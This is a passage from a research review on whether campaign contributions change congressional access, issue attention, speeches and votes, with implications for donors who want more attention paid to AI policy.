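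Staff may instead expect donors to be better informed or more likely to vote, as Kalla and Broockman said in an interview quoted by ThinkProgress. Their emails can't separate these expectations from the effect of money, because "active political donors" sounds more engaged than "concerned constituents". The records experiment avoided this problem by comparing donors with frequent voters. Staffers' answers in the 2017 survey are evidence against the idea that they value what donors know. They said they would be less likely to use information from a donor than from a constituent, and they thought donors were less representative of their district or state.

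CREDO had never mentioned its members' donations in earlier requests, so mentioning them may also have changed what offices inferred about the group. Kalla and Broockman acknowledged that an office could have taken the new wording as a sign that CREDO cared more about this bill, and in *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* they added that it might have sounded like an implicit threat.

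Furnas describes a norm that congressional staff should grant as many meetings as they can, and about 70% of the staffers in his survey said they would probably take the meeting he described. This courtesy would explain why offices agreed to see donors and constituents at similar rates, but not why the donors got meetings with the chief of staff.

Kalla and Broockman argued that the consequences for political equality are the same whatever motive offices have for meeting donors, since most people can't afford to give. But the motive matters to someone deciding whether to donate. If offices want money, they will listen to a donor who might give again, but if they want knowledge, an engineer who understands AI systems might get the same meeting without donating.

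### What a meeting leads to

The CREDO experiment provides almost no evidence about what happened after the meetings. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. The House never voted on the bill. With so few new cosponsors, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect of the meetings.

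In the 2017 survey, about half of the staffers who were likely to take the meeting said they would probably use the visitor's information. Of that half, 29% would probably recommend that their boss side with the visitor. Overall, about one in ten meeting requests would lead to a recommendation. Being a donor didn't improve the odds at that last stage. *More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, found that staff were more willing to act when the supporting evidence came from a think tank that shared their politics. Evidence from a think tank on the other side reduced their willingness by about twice as much.

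Experiments in state legislatures suggest that a good briefing is often not enough to win legislators' support. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two states and randomly chose which legislators would receive their information on which bills. In one experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to explain, compared with 16.3% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other three experiments, the lobbyists used email or post and asked legislators to tweet their support, and their information had no detectable effect.

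In the same state, an aide who worked for the legislature gave other members the same information about veterans' bills. Allowing for differences between the bills, those members were about four percentage points more likely to cosponsor. Legislators apparently discounted information from someone with a cause to promote. The veteran's experiment covered only 24 legislators on his side, and none of the four experiments tested a visitor who was also a donor, so a donor's briefing might do better or worse.

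Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues summarise suggest that the setting and the speaker matter. In one, lobbyists changed legislators' public positions by talking to their staff over dinner, but not by talking to the staff in the capitol building. In the other, a phone call from an interest group's employee had no effect, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. That would favour a donor who lives in the district over one who writes from across the country.

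Repeated contact might also change what legislators and their staff believe voters want. In a survey of senior congressional staff published in 2019, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes found that many misjudged their constituents' opinions on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage, and that these errors were related to contact with campaign donors and corporate interests. Staff may have picked up mistaken views from these contacts, or staff who already held such views may have been more willing to meet with them.

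*Foreign Influence in US Politics* (Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan 2024) uses records of more than 230,000 in-person meetings between agents of foreign governments and US officials from 2000 to 2018, and concludes that foreign lobbying influences government spending. The agents chose whom to meet and when, so estimating the effect of lobbying requires separating it from the reasons for those choices. The paper also covers professional lobbying over public money, where an official can help a client by steering funds. A donor who asks a representative to take up a new issue instead needs hours of the office's time over months or years, more than the 30 minutes CREDO's visitors requested.

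## Whether contributions change what legislators work on and talk about

Legislators have more freedom over how they spend their time than over how they vote. Votes are public, and a member's party, district and past record usually determine them in advance, while outsiders have no clear standard for how many hours a member should spend on milk prices or AI. Political scientists have therefore studied whether money affects what legislators work on as well as how they vote, and have repeatedly found that legislators do more on the subjects their donors care about. Much of this pattern probably comes from whom donors choose to support, and the best estimates of the effect of the money itself are small.

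### Paying allies to work harder

Hall and Wayman (1990) proposed in *Buying Time* that PACs were paying for legislators' time. This would explain why PACs gave so much to legislators who already agreed with them, including many who were sure to win re-election. Such gifts would be wasted if PACs wanted to buy votes or swing elections. A representative from a dairy district will vote with dairy farmers anyway, but may not spend weeks drafting amendments for them and bargaining with colleagues. The representative will do that work only if it is worth more than the best other use of the same hours, and a contribution can make it worth more.

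They expected to see this effect in committees, where a few active members can shape a bill and reporters pay less attention than they do to floor votes. They also suggested that a legislator who opposed the group might fight it less hard after receiving a contribution from it.

Hall and Wayman tested the idea on three bills, each with billions of dollars at stake: a 1982 bill to lower the government's support price for milk, a 1982 job training bill, and a 1983–84 bill to deregulate natural gas prices. Earlier researchers had studied floor votes in the same three policy areas and found little sign that money mattered. Hall and Wayman instead measured how much each member of the responsible House committee took part. They interviewed committee staff and read records of markups, the sessions at which a committee amends a bill, then scored members on attendance, voting, speaking, offering amendments,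 helping to write the main text and negotiating in private.

For each member, they multiplied the money given by interested groups by a measure of how far the member's record favoured those groups. For dairy, they used ratings from the National Farmers Union, so members with high ratings and a lot of dairy money scored highest. They also controlled for the member's formal position on the committee and the importance of the issue in the district, which they measured for the milk bill by the number of dairy cows there.

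In all three committees, supporters who had received more money participated more, but the evidence that money quietened opponents was weak. According to Knowt's *Buying Time*, a set of unsigned study notes on the article, the difference between the lowest and highest scores for money and support corresponded to about a quarter of the participation scale in the dairy and job training cases. This was roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely members differ, and exceeded the effect of sitting on the relevant subcommittee. These figures are second-hand. Because they compare extremes, an ordinary contribution would have a much smaller effect.

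PACs could have produced the same pattern by giving to members they expected to be active. To try to address this, Hall and Wayman first predicted each member's contributions from other characteristics, then checked whether the predicted sums were associated with participation. This works only if those characteristics affect participation solely through money. Their measure also multiplies money by support, so it is higher for members with stronger convictions, who might have worked harder even without the money.

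Moscardelli, La Raja and Kraft (2008), in *Buying Time in the Connecticut Legislature Before Clean Elections*, had the same problem when they repeated the research on a 2006 state bill against outsourcing jobs. They predicted union contributions from each legislator's party and rating from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. But a legislator whom the AFL-CIO rates highly is likely to work hard on a union bill regardless of contributions, so the predicted contributions used in the second stage also reflect the legislator's own views.

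Moscardelli and his co-authors found that members of the state's Labor Committee who had received more union money were more active on the bill. On the two other committees that considered it, union money made no difference. They took this as a sign that unions gave strategically. But the Labor Committee had only 14 members, and the model used four characteristics to explain their activity, so one or two unusually active members could have produced the result.

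### Helping allies instead of paying them

Hall later criticised his own theory in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006). The paper pointed out that the median PAC contribution was well under $1,000 and that a legislator received thousands of contributions each cycle, so one contribution could hardly buy much of a legislator's time. No one could enforce the bargain either, since a legislator could take the money and do nothing. And congressional offices regularly consulted think tanks and public interest groups that had no money to give.

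"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists mainly subsidise legislators who already share their goals. An office may want progress on clean air but lack the time to pursue it. A lobbyist can supply policy analysis, draft legislation and information about which colleagues are undecided. Each hour the office spends on clean air then achieves more, so it does more on the issue without changing its views.

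How much outside help increases an office's work on AI depends on the form of the help. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a month and wants a fifth of its work to be on AI, so it spends 20 hours on the subject. If a non-profit gives it 20 hours of finished work on AI, the office has 120 hours in total and wants 24 of them to go to AI. Its staff need to supply only four of those hours and can move 16 to other subjects, so total work on AI rises by four hours instead of 20. If the non-profit instead adds an hour for every hour the staff spend on AI, for example by drafting text at their request, an office that keeps putting in its own 20 hours gets 40 hours of work. Hall and Deardorff had this second kind of help in mind and compared lobbying to a matching grant.

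Their theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on allies, especially productive ones such as committee chairs, and that lobbyists' help will do little to make undecided legislators or opponents more active. This may be why the randomly assigned briefings that Camp and colleagues studied had so little effect, since many of the legislators may not have wanted to work on those bills.

Hall and Deardorff gave contributions a minor role. A gift of a few hundred dollars might confirm to legislators that a group shares their aims. It might also get a lobbyist's phone call returned and let the lobbyist offer help. Hall and Deardorff suspected that contributions would have little direct effect on effort once researchers accounted for lobbying. The 1990 research could not test this because groups that gave money usually lobbied too, so its estimates captured the effect of both.

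If Hall and Wayman were right, donors to any cause can get an ally to do more just by giving money. If Hall and Deardorff were right, money will achieve little without people who can draft a bill or answer technical questions, and a group with such people may not need the money.

Hall and Deardorff thought lobbyists would instead try to change a legislator's mind only when the legislator had weak views on the subject, a public vote was coming, and the outcome was in doubt. They thought these conditions seldom occurred together. By contrast, they expected campaigns that make an issue more important to voters to make a legislator who supports the cause work harder and an opponent grow quieter, even if neither changed their vote.

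### What donor lists reveal about speeches

*Donor activity is associated with US legislators' attention to political issues* (Goel, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) covers everything that House members said on the floor between 1995 and 2018, rather than single bills. It includes 758 members and 1,002 PACs.

To sort the speeches by subject, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, and set it to find 60 topics. The program treats each speech as a mixture of topics. Averaging these mixtures across a member's speeches gives the share of attention the member gave each topic, which is close to issue attention as defined earlier. Two political scientists then labelled the topics by hand. The main result held when the researchers kept only the 48 topics that concerned policy.

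Next, they trained a statistical model to predict a member's mixture of topics from one kind of information at a time: party, home state, committee seats, or the list of PACs that had given to the member. They trained it on some members, tested it on the rest and repeated this 50 times with different divisions. They scored each prediction as

100 × (U − M) / (U − L).

U is the error from guessing that a member's speeches match the average of the members used in training, M is the error of the model's prediction, and L is the lowest possible error. All three are in bits, a unit of information. A score of 0 means the information did not help the prediction, and 100 means it predicted the member's attention perfectly.

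The list of PACs gave the best predictions over the whole period and in each of the twelve Congresses, although in a few of them its lead could have been due to chance. Only committee seats came close. Adding committee seats to the PAC list improved the predictions, but adding party or state did not. The names of individual PACs were more useful than their industries. The ranking also held with different numbers of topics and with three other topic models.

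The donor lists might have predicted better than party simply because they covered 1,002 PACs, while party had only three values. To check, the researchers gave each member the donor list of another member chosen at random, and the predictions became worse than useless. They also asked the two political scientists to rate the ten PACs that the model tied most closely to each topic, alongside lists of ten random PACs. The experts, who did not know which lists were which, rated the model's choices as more relevant.

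The result ranks predictors rather than estimating effects, so a high score doesn't show how many more speeches a member gives after receiving a contribution. The ranking also can't show whether larger contributions lead to more speeches, because the model included only whether each PAC had given, not how much.

Goel and colleagues take no position on cause, and selection alone could explain why donor lists did so well. PACs choose members for their committee seats, districts and opinions, so knowing which of 1,002 PACs gave to a member reveals a lot about that member. A member whose list contains several crop and dairy PACs probably represents a farming area and sits on the Agriculture Committee, and would talk about farming without the PACs' money. A home state reveals much less, since Illinois has both cornfields and Chicago. Swapping the lists at random shows that they contain relevant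 information about members, but not that the money influences what members talk about.

Their own example illustrates the problem. On 25 and 26 February 2015 John Kline, a Minnesota Republican who chaired the House education committee, spoke against federal education funding and in favour of charter schools. The next day, a trade association of for-profit colleges gave him $5,000; its average gift in that cycle was $1,862. The gift may have rewarded the speeches, but USA Today had reported in 2013 that Kline was promoting legislation to help such colleges and that their contributions to him had risen sharply. By 2015 the two sides had been allies for some time, so the timing of one cheque is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

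The data also leave out the donors most relevant here, because they cover only business and labour PACs, not ideological PACs or individual donors. Even among the included PACs, business contributions predicted speech better than labour contributions did. Issue PACs may choose candidates differently, so their contributions could predict what recipients talk about better or worse than those of business or labour PACs.

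### Following the same members over time

Comparing members with their own past can remove some of the effect of selection. Enns, Kelly and colleagues did this for speeches from 1995 to 2012 in *The power of economic interests and the congressional economic policy agenda* (2016), and later developed their argument in the book *Hijacking the Agenda* (2021). They argued that members use speech to show potential donors where they stand. Donors can take these speeches seriously because speaking time is limited, and a member who talks about the deficit has less time for other subjects.

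The researchers picked economic problems on which nearly everyone wants the same result, so that talking about one suggests how much priority a member gives it. Business groups cared most about the federal deficit and unions about income inequality. Both cared about unemployment, but the researchers expected donors to have little effect on how much attention it got because voters and reporters were already watching it closely. For each subject, they listed relevant phrases and counted how often every member used them.

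Their main test was whether changes in contributions predicted later changes in speech, for example whether a member who received more from labour unions in one election cycle than in the previous one talked more about inequality in the next Congress. Comparing changes removes the effect of anything constant about a member, such as a lifelong dislike of public debt. Using contributions made before the speeches makes it less likely that the money was a reward for them. They also controlled for changes in the member's ideology, moves into the leadership or the other chamber, and which party held Congress and the presidency.

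Members who gained union money talked slightly more about inequality and slightly less about the deficit. A one-standard-deviation increase in union contributions was associated with 0.06 more mentions of inequality and 3.6 fewer mentions of the deficit per member. These shifts equal 0.07 and 0.03 standard deviations of the usual change in speech. Contributions under $200 had no clear effect on any of the three subjects.

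The paper reports a far larger effect for contributions from everyone else, mostly businesses and wealthier individuals. It estimates that one standard deviation more of this money went with about 83 more mentions of the deficit, or 0.8 standard deviations. That number is probably wrong. The whole model explains only 7% of the variation in how members' talk about the deficit changed, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that large. The results table also marks the estimate as significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, even though it is about 26 times its standard error and should easily pass both. A misplaced decimal point would explain both problems. The true effect would then be about eight mentions, or 0.08 standard deviations, close to the results for unions.

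None of the three kinds of contribution affected how often members mentioned unemployment. This is evidence that the money did not simply go to members who were becoming more talkative. The researchers counted mentions rather than shares of speech, so such members should have mentioned unemployment more often too.

Donors may still have learned of a member's plans during the campaign, so the money could have come before the speeches without causing them. The category of other contributors also mixes company PACs with individuals who gave more than $200 for any reason, so it provides little evidence about donors whose gifts are tied to a known issue.

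Enns and colleagues also compared what Congress talked about with the state of the economy. Mentions of unemployment rose and fell with the unemployment rate (a correlation of 0.54), but mentions of inequality barely followed either of two measures of inequality. The correlation for the deficit was 0.57 without the first year and 0.31 with it. They attributed this pattern to the influence of wealthy donors, who worry about deficits more than the public does. The pattern fits their argument, but with only 18 years of data it is weak evidence.

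### Donors follow power and activity

Donors' own behaviour is a strong reason to expect selection. Fouirnaies (2017), in *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?*, studied how companies respond when a legislator gains control over an agenda. Leaders in Congress change too rarely for a detailed comparison, so he used more than 45,000 records of legislators' sessions from all 99 state legislative chambers between 1988 and 2012. He compared the contributions each legislator received before and after becoming a party leader or committee chair with those received by colleagues in the same chamber.

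The average legislator received 1.34% of the industry money given in the chamber. Becoming a party leader raised that share by 0.87 percentage points, and becoming the chair of a typical committee raised it by 0.17 points. Speakers and other presiding officers gained 1.75 points, and speakers gained more where the rules gave them greater power over committee posts and the handling of bills.

Companies directed their contributions particularly towards leaders of the committees that regulate them. When a legislator took over such a committee, their share of that sector's contributions rose by 0.94 percentage points more than their share of other sectors' contributions. Energy, finance, transport and health companies hardly responded to the chairs of other committees. Insurance companies, which the states regulate, responded strongly to new leaders, while defence companies, which depend mostly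 on Washington, barely did. The extra money that party leaders attracted nearly tripled between the late 1990s and the early 2010s.

Fouirnaies suggests that firms may expect policy favours in return, but his data show only what companies are willing to pay, not what they get. The data also show how comparing donations with speeches can mislead. A new energy committee chair has to talk about energy as part of the job, and the position also attracts more money from energy companies. A researcher who ignored the appointment could wrongly conclude that the money led to the speeches.

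Donors respond to what legislators work on as well as to how much power they hold. Political scientists examined House members who ran for re-election between 1990 and 2020 and counted the policy areas in which each one introduced bills. When a member added a business-related area, such as energy or health, business PACs gave that member about $12,300 more on average, in 2020 dollars. The researchers compared each member with the same member in other election cycles, which accounted for lasting differences in fundraising skill. Adding areas such as education or civil rights brought no more money. Over the three decades, the typical member went from introducing bills in about five and a half policy areas to about seven, and most of the growth was in business-related areas.

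The researchers argue that members take up new subjects partly to attract money. Companies compete for the attention of a few experts on each committee, and those that can't get it will support a newcomer who takes an interest in their field. The extra money was larger in years when business was more active in Washington, which fits this argument. But members could equally have taken up new subjects for their own reasons, with PACs noticing afterwards. The extra $12,300 is also only about 0.6% of what the median House incumbent now raises, which is a weak incentive to learn a new field.

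If the argument is right, however, donors can influence members who have never received anything from them. A member may start working on a subject because others who worked on it attracted money. Enns and colleagues would miss this influence because they looked for speeches that followed contributions. The argument also suggests that a donor bloc should make its giving visible to legislators who have not yet taken up its issue.

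### Depending on a few donors

Legislators who rely heavily on a few donors may do less work overall. Parmigiani found in *Campaign contributions and legislative behavior* that members of Congress with more concentrated contributions sponsored fewer bills, gave fewer floor speeches and testified before committees less often. The link with fewer bills was strongest for subjects related to redistribution, such as health and social welfare.

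Parmigiani suggests several reasons for the correlation. Members may be returning favours to top donors who want less legislation of this kind, or trying to keep their support. They may also feel financially secure and take more leisure. But inactive members might instead attract fewer donors and so depend on the few they have. The correlation doesn't show which of these explanations are right.

The finding is consistent with Hall and Wayman's theory that a group might pay opponents to do less. But a cause that wants more attention may not get more work from a member by becoming one of the member's largest donors, and donors who rescue a struggling campaign may be backing someone who does little on any subject.

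### How large the effect could be

Tracking legislators over time reduces selection bias more than comparing them at a single point, but does not eliminate it. A convincing study needs contributions that change for reasons unrelated to the legislator's interest in the subject.

Changes in the law can sometimes help show whether contributions affect legislators' work. In 2008, Connecticut began offering public money to candidates who accepted spending limits, and Moscardelli and colleagues planned to compare legislators' committee work before and after. If union money had been buying effort, the link between union contributions and committee work should have weakened once candidates no longer needed the money. The comparison is flawed because candidates could choose whether to join the programme, and those who joined may have been less interested in donors from the start.

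An experiment would give cleaner evidence. A group could tell randomly chosen offices which issue its donors care about, as CREDO told some offices that its members were donors, and then count speeches and bills over the next two years. But Congress is too small to reveal an effect of the size that Enns and colleagues found for unions. With all 535 members split into two equal groups, researchers would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of 0.07 standard deviations would take about 6,400 members, or twelve Congresses. A null result from a single Congress would therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one.

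An effect of 0.03 to 0.1 standard deviations seems plausible for an ordinary increase in contributions. For the deficit, that is roughly three to eleven more mentions per member over two years, some of which may still reflect selection. The effect could be larger for a committed ally on the committee handling the donors' bill, especially if the donors also provide expert help. Hall and Wayman's figure of about one standard deviation is best read as an upper limit because it compares extremes and includes the effect of lobbying.

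A small increase in attention matters more for an issue that legislators rarely discuss. By Enns and colleagues' count, members of Congress never mentioned income inequality more than 80 times in a year between 1995 and 2012, while mentions of the deficit peaked at more than 30,000. Their estimate implies that if every member had received one standard deviation more from unions, Congress would have mentioned inequality about 32 more times over two years, an increase of at least a fifth. It would also have mentioned the deficit about 1,900 fewer times, a few percent of the peak. Few members have raised severe harm from AI either, so even a small effect could noticeably increase attention to it. But unions had spent decades building relationships with legislators before 1995, and donors who fear AI have only just begun to do so.

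## Whether contributions change votes and laws

Contributions seem to have little effect on how members of Congress vote on prominent bills. Party, constituents and personal beliefs explain most votes, and the apparent effect of money shrinks when researchers account for these factors. The evidence that money matters is stronger for issues that get little public attention, so contributions may do more to shape the details of AI law than to change a final vote.

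### What studies of votes have found

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed 36 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress, on subjects from dairy subsidies to the MX missile. A typical study estimated how well PAC contributions predicted members' votes after controlling for party or ideology. In three out of four cases, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

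"Three out of four" refers to individual estimates rather than whole studies. For 34 of the studies, the review counts 472 estimates, of which 124 were statistically significant in the direction donors would want. Four large studies supplied more than half of the 472 estimates but only a quarter of these significant results. In 18 of the 34 studies, at least half of the estimates were significant in that direction. If money and votes were unrelated, chance would produce only about 12 such estimates among the 472, so there is a link. But most of the studies couldn't distinguish contributions changing votes from donors giving to legislators who already agreed with them, and few gave enough information to work out the size of the effect.

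Ansolabehere and colleagues then ran their own test, comparing House members' US Chamber of Commerce scores from 1978 to 1994 with the money they had received from corporate and union PACs. The Chamber, a business lobby, picks 12 to 20 important bills in each Congress and scores members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. The table shows how many points the score changed, calculated from their estimates, for sums of roughly one standard deviation of what members received.

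| What the comparison accounts for | $60,000 more from corporate PACs | $50,000 more from union PACs | Having a Republican member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, region and the district's partisan leaning | +1.9 | −5.7 | +32.6 |
| Party and everything constant about the district | +0.4 | −2.2 | +40.6 |
| Everything constant about the legislator | +0.1 | −0.7 | not estimated |

When the researchers compared each legislator with their own record in other years (the last row), neither kind of money had an effect distinguishable from zero. Ratings by five other groups, including the AFL-CIO and the League of Conservation Voters, showed similar patterns.

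This comparison can miss long-standing relationships. If a legislator received the same amount from the same donors for twenty years, neither the money nor the votes would change, even if the money were the reason for the votes. The Chamber's score also averages many subjects, so a favour to sugar growers would barely change it. Two earlier studies that compared members with themselves reached opposite conclusions. One covered 35 votes on various subjects and found 5 of 50 estimates significant, while the other covered two banking votes and found all six estimates significant.

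### Why donors spend so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in politics if it could buy policy. The question still applied in 2000, when defence companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. One study of the sugar industry implied an even larger return, estimating that contributions of $192,000 saved a subsidy in 1985 that was worth more than $5 billion over the next five years.

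Ansolabehere and colleagues doubted that such bargains were real, because if they were, companies would have rushed to take them. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit. They concluded that most giving resembles charity, and that people contribute because they care about politics, a friend asks them to and they can afford it. The average individual gift in the 2000 elections was about $115, and a sample of 94 top executives gave only about 0.05% of their pay.

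Other economists have replied that contributions are only a small part of what companies spend to gain political influence. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, added lobbying, politically motivated charity, employees' votes and the value of political connections, and found an average total of about $7 million for each of the largest listed American companies in 2015–16. That was still only about 0.05% of revenue, while such companies typically spend 5 to 10% on research or on marketing. Bombardini and Trebbi also pointed out that a company can threaten to fund a legislator's opponent and never have to spend the money if the legislator gives in.

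Tullock's puzzle is less informative about people who give because they fear AI. Companies should stop giving if they get nothing back, so their small political budgets suggest that they expect little in return. Someone who gives for a cause may continue without seeing any result, so the size of these donors' contributions doesn't show whether the money works.

### Tests that rely on luck

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used share prices to test whether companies benefit from their PACs' contributions. Luck largely decides who wins a nearly tied race, so if politicians reward donors, a company's shares should do better after its PAC's candidate narrowly wins than after a narrow loss. The researchers collected data on nearly 150,000 contributions from corporate PACs in 18,744 congressional, state and governors' races between 1980 and 2010. According to Kellogg Insight's *When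 Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), a win raised the share price by 0.05% on average, which could easily be chance.

For the median company, worth about $1 billion, 0.05% is $500,000. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank, the three researchers said they could rule out an average gain above 0.3%, or about $3 million for a company of that size. But the median company gave only $3,750 per election cycle, spread over several races, so a company could still be earning hundreds of times what it gave.

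Looking only at close races also leaves out powerful members with safe seats, who may have the most to offer. To include less competitive elections, the researchers used odds from a betting website to study 119 Senate races between 2004 and 2010. Companies' share prices did not respond clearly when candidates they had supported became more likely to win. The main results also held when the researchers looked only at governors' or Senate races, or only at elections before or after *Citizens United*.

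*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) reported a far larger gain from close special elections, which fill seats that fall vacant between regular elections. Companies that had supported the winners gained between 1.7% and 6.8% of their value compared with those that had supported the losers. For a billion-dollar company, that would be at least $17 million from the election of one member of Congress. Special elections let researchers study the market's reaction to one result at a time, but there are few of them. The much larger study by Fowler and his co-authors is the better guide to what an ordinary contribution achieves.

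The best recent evidence that donors change legislators' behaviour comes from donors' deaths. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) lists the 1,000 largest individual donors in each election cycle from 2004 to 2018, 278 of whom died during the period. These 278 donors had supported 887 House candidates. Although donors choose whom to support, a death ends the relationship for reasons unrelated to the candidate's prospects. Before the deaths, candidates who lost a donor had done about as well in elections as other candidates.

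Each donor's death reduced the candidate's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points, and the effect was about ten times larger in tight races than in others. Members who lost a donor and still won their elections voted closer to the middle of their party, by about 12% of a standard deviation. They also sponsored bills on a slightly narrower range of subjects, by about 8% of a standard deviation. This suggests that living donors had drawn them slightly away from their party's position and towards additional subjects. The voting measure covers issues that divide the parties internally, such as gun control and abortion, rather than the main disagreements between left and right.

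Another result is less convincing. About half of the legislators sponsored a bill in a policy area related to their donor's company while the donor was alive, and 75% of those legislators sponsored no such bill in the cycle after the donor's death. But there were only about 20 policy areas, and members often change subjects from one Congress to the next. The 75% means little without the same figure for legislators whose donors were still alive.

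Direct gifts explain little of the effect, since a candidate received only about $380 less from the donor in the cycle of the death than in the previous one. Prominent donors had a larger effect than others, and after they died, other people's contributions and interest groups' advertising also changed. Top donors apparently matter because of the people they bring along. The average donor in the study gave between $60,000 and $380,000 per cycle, depending on the year, to candidates and committees combined. The Anthropic researcher who gave $790,000 to help Bores is above that range, but an engineer who gives $7,000 and knows no other donors can't expect the same influence.

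No one has run a comparable experiment with contributions. The nearest equivalents are the randomly assigned briefings in which lobbyists offered state legislators information rather than money. Camp and colleagues found that these briefings had no detectable effect on cosponsorship or tweets.

### Why votes may be the wrong place to look

In *The Influence of Campaign Contributions on Legislative Policy* (2013), the political scientist Lynda Powell accepted that most scholars saw little influence on recorded votes, but argued that voting studies miss important kinds of influence that are harder to observe. A legislator can delay a bill, soften a clause or ask a chair to leave something out, and then vote with the party. Legislators seem to agree that money matters. In a 2002 survey, only 13% of state legislators said that contributions had no effect on the content or passage of bills. The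 survey is weak evidence about the size of the effect, since respondents who thought money mattered slightly would not be among the 13%.

Party control is one reason to expect contributions to have little effect on votes. A member's party shifts their Chamber of Commerce score by 30 to 40 points, and party leaders largely decide which bills the House votes on. Few members are still undecided by the time a bill reaches the floor.

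There are also few votes to study. Bombardini and Trebbi cite a count of 19,315 bills and resolutions in the 2023–25 Congress, of which 614 were enacted. Even the Chamber, which has an interest in most of the economy, scores no more than 20 bills per Congress. Supporters of a narrower cause may find one relevant vote or none, and there is no vote if a donor persuades a committee chair to drop a bill.

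Committees and party leaders settle most provisions before the final vote. Members then vote once on a bill that may contain hundreds of provisions, so a representative who spent months protecting a clause for a donor can cast the same vote as a colleague who never read it.

Companies often give money as if the stages before a floor vote matter more than the vote itself. In *Money in Exile*, Powell and Grimmer (2016) studied members who were forced off committees because their party had lost many seats in an election and had to give up committee places. An exiled member keeps the same district, beliefs and vote on the House floor but loses power over the industries that the committee oversees. Those industries cut their contributions to exiled members and gave to new committee members from the opposite party. They would have had little reason to cut contributions if they were paying for floor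 votes. Partisan groups gave exiled members more, presumably to help them stay in office.

Fouirnaies found a similar pattern in state legislatures. Companies favoured the committees that regulate them, and they also gave considerably more to legislators who became chairs of committees with broad procedural power, such as Rules and Ways and Means. Neither study shows what companies got in return, but Bombardini and Trebbi mention one that suggests an answer. It found that companies lost market power relative to others when a politician they had donated to lost a committee seat through committee exile.

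Some government benefits never require a vote in Congress, so a study of votes would miss them. *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) used close elections to study federal contracts, and found that companies with political influence won more and larger contracts, with less competition and looser oversight, and succeeded in renegotiating the terms. These findings are hard to reconcile with the flat share prices in the much larger study of close elections, unless the extra contracts were worth little to the average company.

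### When money should matter most

Legislators have more freedom to please donors when voters aren't paying attention. Matter and Stutzer (2016), in *Does Public Attention Reduce the Influence of Interest Groups?*, expressed this as a simple calculation. A legislator who wants to be re-elected compares the support gained or lost by taking a public position:

net support = β × Δc + ρ × Δv − o

Here Δc is the change in campaign money, and β converts money into electoral support. Δv is the change in votes if every voter knew about the issue, and ρ is the probability that a voter does know. The last term, o, is the support the legislator could have won by spending the time on something else.

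Suppose that a legislator who backs a bill would receive contributions worth 250 votes, spend time worth 50 votes, and lose 2,000 votes if every voter knew about it. The contributions are worth the same however many voters know, but the legislator gains from backing the bill only if fewer than 10% do.

Matter and Stutzer tested the idea on two bills against online piracy, SOPA in the House and PIPA in the Senate, which the film and music industries supported and internet companies opposed. Few members of the public knew about the bills until 18 January 2012, when Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other sites temporarily shut down in protest. More than four million people reportedly signed Google's petition against the bills. Congress postponed both bills that month.

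Before the protest, contributions predicted legislators' public positions even after accounting for party. A legislator who had received about $30,000 more from the copyright industry than from technology companies was about six percentage points more likely to publicly support stricter law. After the protest, this relationship almost disappeared.

Selection could still explain the earlier link. Legislators with close ties to the industry may also have stated their positions early, so those who spoke after the protest may have been a different group. Internet companies helped organise the protest that drew public attention to the bills, using their websites instead of campaign money to influence Congress.

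*Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) provides stronger evidence, based on 666 House votes from 2005 to 2018. The more money representatives received from groups opposed to their constituents' preferred position, the more likely they were to vote against that position. The link was stronger when natural disasters and other unrelated events drew attention away from politics. A hurricane doesn't change whom donors chose to support, so selection alone can't easily explain why money predicted votes better at those times. A review that averages over all kinds of votes, as most of the earlier research did, could miss an effect that appears mainly when the public is distracted.

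Money should also matter more when the parties have no settled position, because members can then follow donors without defying party leaders. The evidence for this is less direct, consisting mainly of the large effect of party on votes and the finding that donors' deaths changed voting on issues that divide parties internally.

Donors are also likely to have more influence on technical issues, because voters and reporters rarely follow the details and members have few staff to check them. The average member had about 15 staff in 2021–22, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises all of Congress, had 600 employees in 2023. Companies and other groups spent more than $4 billion on lobbying that year. But on technical questions Congress may need expertise more than money, as Hall and Deardorff's theory implies.

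### AI law

Proposed laws on advanced AI initially had all three features: few voters had heard of them, neither party had an agreed position, and the important questions were technical. For example, a law has to define which AI models it covers, and a slightly higher threshold could exempt most developers.

Public attention has since grown, and a 2025 dispute over state AI laws shows how much it can matter. In May the House passed a large budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws this way is called preemption. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was in it. State officials from both parties and child safety groups then campaigned against the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version.

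Large technology companies wanted a single national rule, but their money didn't save the clause once senators had to vote on it in public. The Senate vote alone doesn't show that contributions were irrelevant, because the clause had already passed the House without a separate vote, at the stage where donors are most likely to have influence. The episode resembles the defeat of the piracy bills, but it is a single case, and Republicans disagreed with one another about preemption.

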